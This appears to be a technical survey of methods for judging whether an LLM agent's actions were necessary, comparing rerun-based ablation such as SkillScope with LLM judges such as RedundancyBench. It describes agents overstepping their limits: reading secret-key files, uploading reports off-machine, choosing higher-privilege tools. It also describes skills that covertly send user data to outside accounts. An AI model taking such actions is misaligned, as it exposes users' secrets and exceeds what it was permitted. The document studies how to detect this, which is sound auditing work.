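# Testing whether an LLM agent's action was necessary by rerunning the task without it

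## What makes an agent's action necessary

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by choosing actions in a loop and reading their results. An action is one operation that touches the agent's environment, such as a tool call, a file read, a command or an upload. A run's trace is the ordered record of its actions, with their arguments and results. Agents often do more than the task requires. To find unnecessary actions, one can run the task again without a given action and compare the traces and results of the two runs. A new execution of the task is called a rerun, and a rerun without the action being tested is an ablated run. Using a static judge takes fewer resources. This is a language model that reads the trace or the code and decides whether the action was necessary without executing anything. Both methods require a definition of "necessary", and researchers have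 defined it in different ways.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe an assistant for software repositories that makes the difficulty plain. In a simplified version, a user asks the agent to look through the recent commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and write a local summary of the risky ones. Before it answers, the agent takes five actions:

1. It reads the commit log.
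2. It reads the diffs, which list the lines that each commit changed.
3. It reads a file of secret keys.
4. It writes a report to disk.
5. It uploads the report to a server.

The user wanted something local, so the upload was unnecessary. If the user had also asked the agent to synchronise the report with the team's server, the same upload, with the same code and arguments, would have been half of the task. Neither request requires reading the key file. As a working definition, an action is unnecessary if removing it still leaves the requested task completed, under a stated standard of completion. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as removal and what counts as completion.

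### Why people want the verdict

The oldest reason to care whether an action was necessary comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder supported this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An administrator can fix a payroll program's privileges once because its job stays the same for years, whereas an agent's job changes with every request.

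Wu, Wang and colleagues examined 68,312 skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of them. One skill's declared purpose was to track a user's work sessions locally and draw a heatmap, but its instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect network settings and command history to transmit.

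Other researchers look for unnecessary actions to save money. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to call tools sparingly, starts from 221 runs by two Qwen models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take search and other tools to answer. A judge found that 82.8% of the runs contained a call that could be removed or merged with a neighbouring call, and that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) covers 4,644 runs. The 213 with the heaviest redundant checking cost 18 times as much as the median clean run and succeeded no more often. But this figure compares different runs, and hard tasks may cause both more checking and higher costs, so removing the checks might not cut the cost eighteenfold.

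When a run fails, developers want to know which action caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labels assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They ask for a run in which the action is changed, or for an estimator validated against such runs.

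### Two definitions

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, built RedundancyBench, a benchmark of 200 successful customer-service runs in which each agent step carries a label, redundant or necessary. Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be its result: 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not. A step t bundles the agent's reasoning, its action and the observation that came back. Write τ₋ₜ for the trace with step t deleted and every other step unchanged. Then

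Δₜ(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ₋ₜ) = 1; otherwise Δₜ(τ) = 0.

A step is redundant when Δₜ(τ) = 1. If the original run failed, Z(τ) is 0, so no step in it can count as redundant, even if it contributed nothing.

The SkillScope definition starts from a skill σ and a user's prompt p. The trace of the skill's execution under that prompt is τ(σ, p). For an action a, the symbol σ⊖a stands for the same skill with a removed or neutralised. To neutralise an action is to leave its place in the program but make it do nothing, so that the surrounding code still runs. The action is unnecessary under the prompt when two conditions hold together (∧ means "and"):

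Unnec(a, p) = CorePresₚ(τ(σ, p), τ(σ⊖a, p)) ∧ GoalSatₚ(τ(σ, p), τ(σ⊖a, p)).

CorePresₚ holds if the ablated run keeps the core flow of the task and the side effects that the prompt requires. GoalSatₚ holds if the ablated run still achieves what the user wanted, judged with the original run as context. The two outputs need not be identical. Removing the upload violates neither condition when the user asked for a local summary, but it violates CorePresₚ when the user asked to synchronise, because the upload is then a required side effect.

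The formulas can give opposite verdicts, even though they look alike. RedundancyBench's formula keeps everything after the deleted step as recorded, while SkillScope's executes the skill a second time, and the agent may act differently. In the recorded run, the agent took the commits' identifiers from the log and used them to open the diffs. If only the log read is deleted from the record, the later steps still contain the right identifiers and the report still appears. The run therefore counts as a success, and the log read is judged redundant. In an ablated run, the agent never sees the identifiers in the log. Unless it finds them some other way, it cannot open the diffs, so the summary fails and the log read is judged necessary.

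Deleting the write to disk while leaving every other step unchanged leaves the user without a report, so the write is necessary. But an agent that reruns the task may save the report with a different command, which makes the original write look unnecessary.

Taken literally, the frozen version would count almost every read in a trace as unnecessary, since later steps already reflect what the agent learned from it. Hu and colleagues evidently did not mean this. Their labels come from rules and from six human experts, who considered the logical relations among steps and needed about an hour per trace. Nobody executed the shortened traces. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, treats each step as dependent on all the steps before it, and therefore re-executes everything after the step it changes. This is the better model for testing whether the agent could have managed without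 an action, but it makes the verdict depend partly on how well the agent can work around the missing action.

### Permission, usefulness and blame

An authorised action falls within what the user's request permits, whether or not the task needs it. Opening the project's README file would probably be authorised but unnecessary. An action can also be necessary but unauthorised. If the newest commits are on a private server and the agent can fetch them only with a token from the key file, reading that file is necessary, but the user may never have agreed to it. Rerunning the task without an action can provide evidence that it was necessary, but not that the user permitted it. In SkillScope, Wu, Wang and colleagues check permission separately, by comparing the prompt with the operation, the data source, the destination and the side effects. They call an action over-privileged if it is unauthorised,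 unnecessary or both, so their count of 6,590 skills does not show how many contained unnecessary actions.

Removing an action also cannot show whether a weaker one would have been enough. If the agent reads the commit log with an administrator's credentials, removing the read makes the task fail, even though a read with ordinary credentials would have worked. To detect this, a tester has to rerun the task with a weaker action in place of the original. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents commonly choose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one is sufficient, and do so more often after a tool fails temporarily. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran that paper's 544 scenarios on eight models. Showing each tool's privilege in its description cut over-privileged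 choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help.

A model can need help that a tool fails to give, and an unneeded call can make an answer worse as well as cost money. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that a model needs a tool on a question if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable threshold. They define the tool's utility as the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. They tested GPT-OSS-120B on 500 questions about named entities, with and without web search. The model needed help on 350, and search improved only 44% of those answers. On the 150 questions it already answered well, search made 32% of the answers worse.

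Whether an action was necessary for the task is a separate question from whether it was to blame for a harm. Suppose the report contained the secret keys and the upload leaked them. The upload was necessary for the leak, though not for the task. Even so, the run may have gone wrong earlier. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harm is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. Here, the decision may date from when the agent loaded instructions that included an upload. Shah's method changes a step, reruns the task from that point and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Changing an action the task never needed can still produce a large shift. Shah validated the method on synthetic models with planted causes, which differ considerably from a working agent.

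Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that erasing an action from the history an agent sees does not undo the action's changes to the world. If the agent wrote a report to disk and the tester erases the write from the history but leaves the report in place, the tester measures only the effect of the agent seeing the record of the write. To measure the total effect of the write, the tester has to restart from before it happened.

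### What a verdict is relative to

The two requests in the repository example show that necessity depends on the task. It also depends on the agent. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on any question it failed at least once. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14.5% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52.1%. Model size does not explain all of the variation, since Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator about twice as often as the smaller Qwen3-4B. All four models are small, and stronger ones would presumably need it less. A developer who changes an agent's model therefore cannot assume that earlier findings about which actions were necessary still hold.

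Whether an action counts as necessary also depends on how often the agent must fail without it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a tool necessary if the model fails when forced to answer directly. A model that is right nine times in ten without the tool would most likely not need it by that rule, but would under the ten-run rule.

For whole tasks, the corresponding choice is what counts as completing the task. In the repository example, nearly every action is necessary if the new summary must match the old one word for word. If any summary is acceptable, the agent may not even need to read the diffs, because it could write a less detailed summary from the commit titles alone.

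An average can also hide changes in single runs. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark removable text in a coding agent's runs, deleted the marked text from the first quarter of each run and let the agent continue. The share of solved tasks stayed at 81.7%, but three runs that had succeeded now failed, and three that had failed now succeeded. Judged by average success, the deleted text was waste, but it is unclear from these figures whether the deletion or chance caused the three new failures.

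The remaining choice is whether to judge an action by what was known before it or in hindsight. Suppose the agent opens twelve diffs and nine turn out to contain only formatting changes. In hindsight those nine reads were unnecessary, but the agent could not have known that without opening them. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, call an action redundant only if it reveals no new information, causes no task-relevant change of state and satisfies no precondition for a later step. They judge this solely from information available before the action, so the nine reads would not count as redundant. Hu and colleagues judge in hindsight. If a user wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent also looks up FA-1002, they call the extra lookup a redundant "exploratory step". Zeng and colleagues put such detours in a separate category from strict waste.

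The LAMB test comes from research on agents in simulated households and similar text worlds, and it fits security poorly. Reading the key file reveals new information, so it is not redundant under the three conditions as written. Ding and colleagues also give a looser wording, which requires an action to advance the task or resolve an uncertainty that matters to it. Under that wording, reading the key file is unnecessary, as expected.

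An ablated run shows in hindsight how the task went without the action, not what the agent had reason to expect. This is useful for deciding which permissions to withdraw from a workflow that will run again, but it is an unfair way to grade the agent's judgement. Wu, Lee and colleagues likewise treat the policy of calling a tool exactly when it turns out to help as an upper bound, because no agent can see both outcomes in advance.

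### Counting errors

Both reruns and static judges look for unnecessary actions, so "unnecessary" is the positive verdict.

| | Verdict: unnecessary | Verdict: necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Action really unnecessary** | true positive | false negative |
| **Action really necessary** | false positive | true negative |

Flagging the diff reads as unnecessary would be a false positive, and acting on it would ruin the summary. Failing to flag the upload would be a false negative, and the agent would keep sending the report off the machine. Hu and colleagues count errors in the same way. SkillScope counts over-privileged actions or skills as positives, so flagging a necessary but unauthorised action is correct there but would be a false positive in a test of necessity alone. Sun and colleagues code "tool necessary" as 1, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

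## Judging necessity by reading the record

A tester sets up a static judge by writing a prompt that contains some or all of the trace, a definition of an unnecessary action, and instructions for how to answer. Each of these affects the verdicts.

Hu and colleagues compared three amounts of context. In the narrowest setting, the judge sees the user's request and one step. In the middle setting, it also sees the three steps on either side. Both settings take one call to the judge per step, so a trace of 40 steps takes 40 calls. In the widest setting, the judge reads the whole trace and lists all the redundant steps in one call.

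In *ET-Agent*, a method for training agents to use search and Python efficiently, Chen, Dong and Dou (2026) had GPT-4o read whole traces and say only whether each contained a redundant or ineffective call. This shows how common waste is, but not where it occurs. To repair a trace, they prompt the agent's own model to find the earliest redundant step and suggest a simpler replacement. The agent then continues from the replacement. Its later steps may change as a result, so there is little point in judging the original ones beforehand.

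*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training data for agents, uses a judge to score every call 1 if it was necessary and 0 if it was redundant. Under the prompt, the judge must identify the user's goal first, and check where each call's parameters came from before scoring it. The judge in *CARE-PO* writes one line of reasoning about each call, then labels the call as necessary or as one of five kinds of waste, such as reconfirming a settled fact.

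Testers also have to decide whether to show the judge the correct answer. The yes-or-no prompt in *ET-Agent* and the labelling in *CARE-PO* both include it. Seeing the answer helps a judge recognise which search results led to it, but can also make a search that ruled out a wrong candidate look pointless. Most real requests have no reference answer to show.

### Three definitions applied to the same actions

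Chen and colleagues count a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, is "unused in later reasoning" or does not contribute to the final answer. Tian and colleagues count a call as necessary if the user's goal would be impossible or very difficult to reach without it. They also require the call to have correct parameters and to bring new information or progress at minimal cost. In *CARE-PO*, a call is redundant if one could delete it or merge it into a neighbouring call.

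The repository assistant from the previous section took five actions for a user who wanted a local summary of risky commits. Read literally, the three definitions imply these labels:

| Action | Chen and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | *CARE-PO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the commit log | necessary | necessary | redundant if mergeable |
| Read the diffs | necessary | necessary | necessary |
| Read the key file | redundant if unused | redundant | redundant |
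| Write the report to disk | unclear | necessary | necessary |
| Upload the report | redundant | redundant | redundant |

The log read is redundant in the last column because Git can print the log and the diffs with a single command. The agent could have merged the two reads, but that does not make the log read unnecessary in the sense used here, since the agent may need the identifiers in the log. The 68.0% of calls that the *CARE-PO* judge found removable includes calls that the agent could only have combined, so it is not an estimate of how many actions were unnecessary.

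Tian and colleagues similarly count a series of separate calls as redundant when the tool accepts several items at once, so an agent that opened twelve diffs one by one could lose points. They also give 0 to any call whose parameters the model invented. If the agent guessed a branch name correctly, the call would score 0 even though the summary depended on it. This is reasonable when selecting good examples for training, but the score then measures the quality of the call as well as its necessity.

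The definition in *ET-Agent* works well for question answering, where a call's purpose is to return information, but less well for actions that change something. Writing or uploading a file usually returns only a confirmation, which nothing later in the trace uses. If the user had asked the agent to synchronise the report with the team's server, a judge who applied the definition literally would still call the upload redundant, while the goal-based definition in *ASTRA* would make it necessary. A sensible judge might count the uploaded report as part of the "final answer", but the prompt doesn't specify whether to do so.

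The key file poses a worse problem. If the agent copied the secret keys into its report, their contents contributed to the output, so the read no longer meets the definition of redundant, even though a security reviewer would want to catch it. A judge given the earliest-step prompt would also report at most one problem per pass, so if it stopped at the key file, it would not report the upload.

### RedundancyBench

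Hu and colleagues built the most direct test of such judges. They ran Qwen-3.6-Plus on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of 278 runs, they kept the 200 that succeeded, which had over 8,000 steps in total. The benchmark's fixed set of tools limits how much redundancy arises naturally, so they also inserted artificial redundant steps to simulate unexpected situations. The results therefore combine how well a judge spots the agent's own redundant steps with how well it spots the inserted ones.

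The labels cover four types of redundancy:

- An abnormal step is a tool call that fails by accident, for example because of a network error.
- A duplicated step has the same tool, arguments and output as an earlier one.
- An incorrect step calls an irrelevant tool, or one that cannot work yet, such as a customer lookup before the agent has the customer's ID.
- An exploratory step is part of the search for a solution but does not contribute directly to it.

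Labelling took three rounds and about 200 hours in total. First, rules flagged repeated calls with identical results, calls outside the benchmark's reference list of actions, and messages with error-related keywords. Six experts then corrected the flags, explaining each correction and giving their confidence in it. Finally, the experts checked samples of one another's work and redid any labels on which they seriously disagreed. Because the labels do not come from reruns, a judge could agree with all of them and still be wrong about which actions were necessary.

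Hu and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The trace-level score is the share of traces that a judge correctly classifies as containing at least one redundant step or none. The step-level score uses precision P, the share of flagged steps that are really redundant, and recall R, the share of redundant steps that the judge flags. It combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

for each trace, and averages the results. Suppose a trace has four redundant steps, and a judge flags ten steps, including two of the four. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 29%.

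That is roughly the best average in the study. The step-level scores below are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the three domains.

| Judge | Context | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | one step | 3.4 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| | window | 18.7 | 7.9 | 46.3 | 24.3 |
| | whole trace | 21.0 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | one step | 3.5 | 1.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
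| | window | 19.3 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 24.9 |
| | whole trace | 19.1 | 5.8 | 43.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | one step | 9.7 | 4.6 | 20.2 | 11.5 |
| | window | 18.7 | 8.1 | 34.7 | 20.5 |
| | whole trace | 12.5 | 4.0 | 23.7 | 13.4 |

In the version dated 28 May 2026, Hu and colleagues report 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the window, as the best score because of an arithmetic error. The printed step-level averages for GPT-5.4 include the airline domain twice and omit telecom, where the model did best. The averages for the other two models match the means of the three domains. GPT-5.4's printed average with the whole trace is 16.69%, but the correct mean is 28.79%, the highest in the table.

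Even the corrected score is poor, so the main conclusion still holds, but the conclusion about context does not hold for every model. Hu and colleagues report that a moderate amount of context works best, since the whole trace distracts the judge with irrelevant material. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o fit this, but GPT-5.4 improved with each increase in context. The whole-trace setting also requires the judge to label every step in one answer, which could have lowered the scores, as could the extra context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its reasoning mode switched on and GPT-5.4 did not, so GPT-5.4 might do even better with it on.

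The prompts may account for some of the errors. They tell the judge to mark "suspicious" calls as redundant, which encourages false positives. The single-step and window prompts also end by asking whether "this trajectory" contains redundant actions, even though the judge is supposed to assess only one step. A judge that took the question literally could flag a necessary step because a neighbouring step was redundant.

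At the level of whole traces, the scores look much better:

| Judge | Context | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | one step | 40.0 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 43.2 |
| | window | 77.5 | 43.2 | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| | whole trace | 77.5 | 43.2 | 94.6 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | one step | 40.0 | 29.1 | 66.1 | 45.1 |
| | window | 72.5 | 45.5 | 87.5 | 68.5 |
| | whole trace | 72.5 | 40.9 | 73.2 | 62.2 |
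| GPT-4o | one step | 57.5 | 34.1 | 67.0 | 52.9 |
| | window | 70.0 | 43.2 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| | whole trace | 52.5 | 34.1 | 55.4 | 47.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that language models can handle this coarser task, but the judges may have flagged at least one step in every retail trace. GPT-5.4 scored exactly 43.18% on retail both with the window and with the whole trace, and GPT-4o scored the same with the window. These identical scores would result if the judges flagged every retail trace and 43.18% of those traces contained redundancy. A judge that flagged everything would score well wherever redundancy was common, without detecting any of it.

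Traces with no redundant steps may also distort the step-level scores. When the judge rightly flags nothing in such a trace, F1 is undefined, and a common convention sets it to zero. If Hu and colleagues followed that convention, a perfect judge would score well below 100%, especially in retail.

Showing the judge the benchmark's reference actions helped. In the airline domain, GPT-4o's step-level score rose from 9.7% to 22.9% with one step, from 18.7% to 20.9% with the window and from 12.5% to 24.4% with the whole trace. But one of the labeling rules flagged any call outside the same reference list, so some of the gain may come from seeing part of the basis for the labels rather than from understanding the task better. Trace length had no consistent effect on GPT-4o's scores, and shorter traces were sometimes harder.

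### Why judges misread traces

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor step-level scores to dependencies between steps. An early step may supply a fact that the agent uses much later, and a judge that misses the connection labels the early step redundant. Their traces have up to 110 steps, and a window of three steps on either side of the judged step cannot show its connection to a step twenty away.

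Changes to the environment are harder to follow than facts, because later steps may not refer to them. Suppose the repository assistant switches to the release branch at the start and reads the diffs many steps later, with a command that might not name the branch. To see that the switch mattered, the judge has to keep track of the repository's state while reading the record.

The opposite mistake is to judge an action necessary because it looks relevant, even though its result goes unused. For example, the assistant might fetch a list of contributors, which could plausibly help it assess risky commits, and then write a report without using the list. A judge that sees only the fetch can rely on little besides its plausibility. Given the whole trace, the judge can look for later uses of the list, but it has to do this for every result.

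Even this does not settle whether an action was necessary, because an agent can use a result it did not need. One trace in *ET-Agent* concerns a question about the Umchabezi River in Zimbabwe. The agent's first search shows that the river flows into the Mzingwane, and its second shows that the Mzingwane flows into the Limpopo, which is the answer. The agent then runs a Python command that prints "Limpopo River", supposedly to verify this. Any reasonable judge would reject the Python call, since printing a string verifies nothing. The second search looks necessary, but a model that already knew where the Mzingwane ends could have answered without it, and the trace does not show what this model would have answered. Conversely, an agent can follow a style guide it read earlier without mentioning it, and a judge looking for use "in later reasoning" would wrongly flag that read as unnecessary.

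*CARE-PO* includes a partial remedy for missed dependencies. After a judge reduces a successful trace to the steps it considers essential, a second judge is prompted to presume that the first removed too much. It checks that every name or entity a step requires comes from the question or an earlier result, that the chain of evidence holds together, and that an agent could complete the task in so few steps. If a check fails, the first judge tries again. This targets the right mistake, but the second judge also relies on reading alone.

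Training results in *CARE-PO* suggest that judges may also make the opposite mistake of calling actions necessary when the task does not require them. With the setting that most discouraged calls, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 8.26 calls per question to 3.42, while its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. By the judge's labels, 21% of the calls it stopped making had been necessary. The judge may have been wrong about some of them, or they may have been necessary only for the original model's way of solving the task. The trained model may also have failed some questions the original model solved and solved others it failed, which the overall success rates would not show.

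### Rules and lists of expected actions

Some unnecessary actions are easy enough to find without a language model. A program can compare each call with the earlier ones and flag those with the same tool, arguments and result. *CARE-PO* also uses a looser rule for near-duplicates. It represents the arguments of two calls as sets of tokens, A and B, and calculates their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

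The similarity of two texts is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, their arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8, and its result has a similarity of at least 0.9 to an earlier result. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge independently labeled 99.8% of these removable.

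The agreement is reassuring only for the easiest cases. The untrained model made about 4,100 of the 7,964 calls, and the judge found 61% of those, or about 2,500, removable. Even if every near-duplicate came from that model, nearly half of those 2,500 calls would have no support from the rule. These remaining calls, such as irrelevant searches and excessive checking, require judgement.

Repeated calls are still worth finding. In the *CARE-PO* diagnosis, 68.1% of traces with repeated calls ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42.2% of traces with calls that brought no new information. These groups overlap, and a hard question may cause both the repetition and the wrong answer. At worst, the agent repeats calls until it reaches its call limit and never answers.

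A duplicate action can still be necessary. If an agent edits code and reruns a failed test, an identical failure shows that the edit did not work. A rule should therefore flag a repeated read only if nothing relevant could have changed since the last one. Tian and colleagues allow repeated reads that fetch the latest state and repeated calls to tools whose output is random.

Exact matching also misses repetition in a different form. *TraceLite* (2026), a study of how to shorten coding agents' histories, describes a trace in which two different tool operations returned the same Git diff. Across the traces it examines, 41.75% of tool results overlapped with at least one other result in the same trace. Overlapping results can still differ in the line that matters, so this figure is not the share of unnecessary actions.

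Matching actions by meaning catches more repetition but can make the agent perform worse. *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* describes a filter that runs while the agent works and compares actions by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. If a new action is too similar to an earlier one, the filter skips it and notifies the agent. On a sample of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the filter raised the answer score by up to 10% and cut calls to the model by 5–6%. It helped Qwen models but made LLaMA models worse, either because it skipped searches they needed or because its messages disrupted their work.

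Failed calls are also easy to detect, from status codes or error messages. A call that never reached its server contributed nothing, and Hu and colleagues count such calls as redundant. Tian and colleagues treat a retry as necessary after a timeout but not after a clear error. This distinction was especially relevant to their work because they deliberately made 20% of their simulated tool calls fail. Rules need some care here too, because an error about a missing file may lead the agent to the right one, and a payment that timed out may still have gone through.

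If a benchmark lists the expected actions for a task, a program can compare that list with the agent's actions to find any extra ones. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used this comparison in *Beyond Task Completion*, which introduces a framework called Procedure-Aware Evaluation, to check a GPT-5 judge on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The judge read the company's policy, the benchmark's reference information and the full transcript, and reported 67 unnecessary calls. In 60 of these cases (89.6%), the agent had taken at least one action outside the expected set.

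The 89.6% is not the share of flagged calls that the judge got right, because any excess action counts as confirmation, even if the judge flagged a different one. If most runs contained some excess action, a judge that flagged calls at random would also score highly, so the figure needs to be compared with the share of all runs that contained one. The judge had also seen the reference information. The check covers only calls that the judge flagged, so it doesn't measure how many unnecessary calls the judge missed. Cao and colleagues also had people check 150 of the judge's findings, and these reviewers confirmed 89.3%, but that sample excluded unnecessary calls.

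The expected set can be wrong. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the rules did not allow the agent to cancel or change. The agent refused, then offered a new booking for $186. The policy permitted this, but the benchmark's designers had not anticipated it. The simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the benchmark recorded a success. If the agent had booked the flight, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, and the comparison with the expected set would have marked the booking as excess.

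## Running the task again without the action

A static judge can only infer what would have happened without an action, whereas an ablated run lets the tester watch it happen. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an action to test.
2. Write a request that leads the agent to take the action, and supply any files or services the task needs.
3. Run the task with the action in place.
4. Run it again with the action removed or neutralised.
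5. Compare the two traces and results to see whether the agent still completed the task.

SkillScope, the system that Wu and colleagues built to find over-privileged actions in agent skills, automates all five steps.

### From a skill to test requests

A skill contains metadata such as its name and description, a file of instructions in ordinary language and, often, scripts. The agent first reads the metadata to see whether the skill suits the request, then loads the instructions and runs the scripts they mention. An action can therefore come from a sentence in the instructions or from a line of code.

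SkillScope represents the instructions and scripts in one graph. Each action becomes a node that records where it came from, what operation it performs and on what object, so "sync the report to the incident endpoint" becomes (instruction, send, report). Conditions such as "if the user asks for details" get their own nodes. The edges show the order of the steps, the data flow between them, where an instruction starts a script and where the script's output returns to the instructions. To build the graph, SkillScope uses parsing rules and a language model on the instructions, and a code parser on the scripts. Every node keeps a pointer to its source text, which SkillScope later uses to find what to delete.

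A language model then screens each action, using the skill's declared purpose and the steps before and after the action. It drops actions that fit the purpose and keeps those that look excessive or that could be excessive depending on the request. For the repository assistant, it should drop the step that reads the commit log and keep the upload and the step that reads the key file. In 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand, this screening reduced 2,113 actions to 410 candidates.

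The screening is itself a static judgement, so an action that the model wrongly drops never gets a rerun. The model also screens for excess privilege, not waste. If the assistant read the same diffs twice, the second read would fit the skill's purpose, so the model would drop it. A developer who wants to cut costs would need another way to choose candidates, such as the rules for duplicate calls in the previous section.

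To test a candidate, SkillScope needs requests that make the agent reach it. It follows paths through the graph from the starting point to the candidate, and a language model turns each path into a request that suits the skill. For the skill that tracks work sessions, Wu and colleagues give examples such as "Show my deep-work heatmap locally" and "Generate the report and send it to Alex on Telegram". Both can lead the agent to the instruction that sends the report, but the user asks for that only in the second. SkillScope uses a request only if it triggers the intended path when the agent runs. On the labelled skills, it produced such requests for 249 of 261 paths. It generates no requests for behaviour missing from the graph, such as an action hidden in a third-party library.

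Many requests also need input, so SkillScope can create a small data file, a document, a placeholder image or a toy repository with a few files and commits. If the skill calls an outside service, SkillScope can build a mock server from a short specification of the service's interface. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not extend easily to specialised data or to services that require a login.

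Simple test files can also bias the verdict. If a toy repository has three small commits with clear titles, the agent may be able to summarise them without opening the diffs, so opening them looks unnecessary. In a real repository with a hundred commits titled "fix", the agent would have to read the diffs.

### The original run and the ablated run

SkillScope runs the skill twice on each request, once as published and once without the candidate action. It isolates files, network connections and commands in both runs, and records each run's trace and final output. The test applies only if the agent takes the candidate action when running the published skill.

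In the repository example, the original run has the same trace under both requests: read log, read diffs, read keys, write report, upload report. If nothing else changes, removing one action at a time should give these results:

| Action removed | Request | Trace of the ablated run | Where the report ends up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload report | Local summary | Read log, read diffs, read keys, write report | On disk | Unnecessary |
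| Upload report | Summary and synchronisation | Read log, read diffs, read keys, write report | On disk only | Necessary |
| Read keys | Local summary | Read log, read diffs, write report, upload report | On disk and on the server | Unnecessary |
| Read keys | Summary and synchronisation | Read log, read diffs, write report, upload report | On disk and on the server | Unnecessary |

The two runs without the upload have identical traces. The verdicts differ because the second user asked for a copy on the server. In SkillScope, a language model reaches each verdict using the request, both traces and both outputs.

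SkillScope combines this verdict with its separate check of whether the request permits the action, Authₚ(a), and flags the action if

¬Authₚ(a) ∨ Unnec(a, p),

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Under the local request, the upload is both unauthorised and unnecessary. Under the synchronisation request it is neither, so SkillScope leaves it alone. Because either failing is enough, the rerun can change the outcome only for an authorised action. An unauthorised one gets flagged whatever the rerun shows.

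When a task allows partial success, a yes-or-no verdict loses information. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) instead take the value of the result with the action and subtract the value of the result without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues use a similar approach for tools.

### How to remove an action

When an action comes from the instructions, SkillScope deletes the sentence that calls for it. This is easy, but later instructions may depend on the action. If the next line tells the agent to include the server's link in its answer, the agent no longer has the link and might leave it out, ask the user for it or make one up. The agent may also take the action anyway, since it can decide for itself to look at a configuration file, so the tester has to confirm that the action is missing from the ablated trace before drawing any conclusion.

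Deleting code is riskier. Suppose the repository assistant's script contains these lines:

```python
keys = read_keys(".env")
report = summary + "\n".join(keys)
save(report)
```

If the tester deletes the first line, the second fails because `keys` no longer exists, and the script never saves the report. The tester would conclude that reading the key file was necessary, although the user had no use for the keys. This is a false negative, because the deletion itself broke the script.

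SkillScope tries to avoid such failures by neutralising code that is closely tied to its surroundings, keeping the function but replacing its body with an immediate return. The variable `keys` then exists, so code that only passes it along still works. In this script, however, the immediate return gives Python's empty value, `None`, which the second line cannot join into text, so the script still crashes before it saves the report. An immediate return is safest for functions whose result no other code uses, such as one that sends a file and returns nothing. It can also remove too much. If one function both formats and uploads the report, emptying it removes the formatting as well.

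Returning a dummy result avoids the crash. If `read_keys` returns an empty list, the script adds nothing to the summary and still saves the report, so the test correctly counts the read as unnecessary. If a run without the action crashes at the first line that uses the missing value, the tester should try again with a dummy result before calling the action necessary.

But a dummy result gives the agent false information. An empty list of keys does little harm here, while an empty commit log would lead the agent to believe that nobody had changed the code, and it might report this to the user. A dummy error message is less misleading, but it can cause the agent to retry or look for workarounds, such as switching to a higher-privilege tool.

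When an action changes something, replacing it with a dummy confirmation can produce a false positive, in which a necessary action is judged unnecessary. Suppose the user asks the agent to synchronise a report with a server, and the tester replaces the upload with a function that returns "upload successful". The agent then tells the user that the report is on the server. A judge that relies on this answer would call the task complete and the upload unnecessary. The tester therefore has to check whether the report reached the mock server.

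The tester can also change only what an action returns. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search in several steps, deletes one of the ten documents returned by a search and lets the agent continue. Repeating this for every document shows which ones made a difference, even when the search as a whole was necessary. Replacing a result is one of five possible interventions that Shah lists. The others are drawing the action again from the same model, forcing a particular action, editing the history, and switching to another model from that point on.

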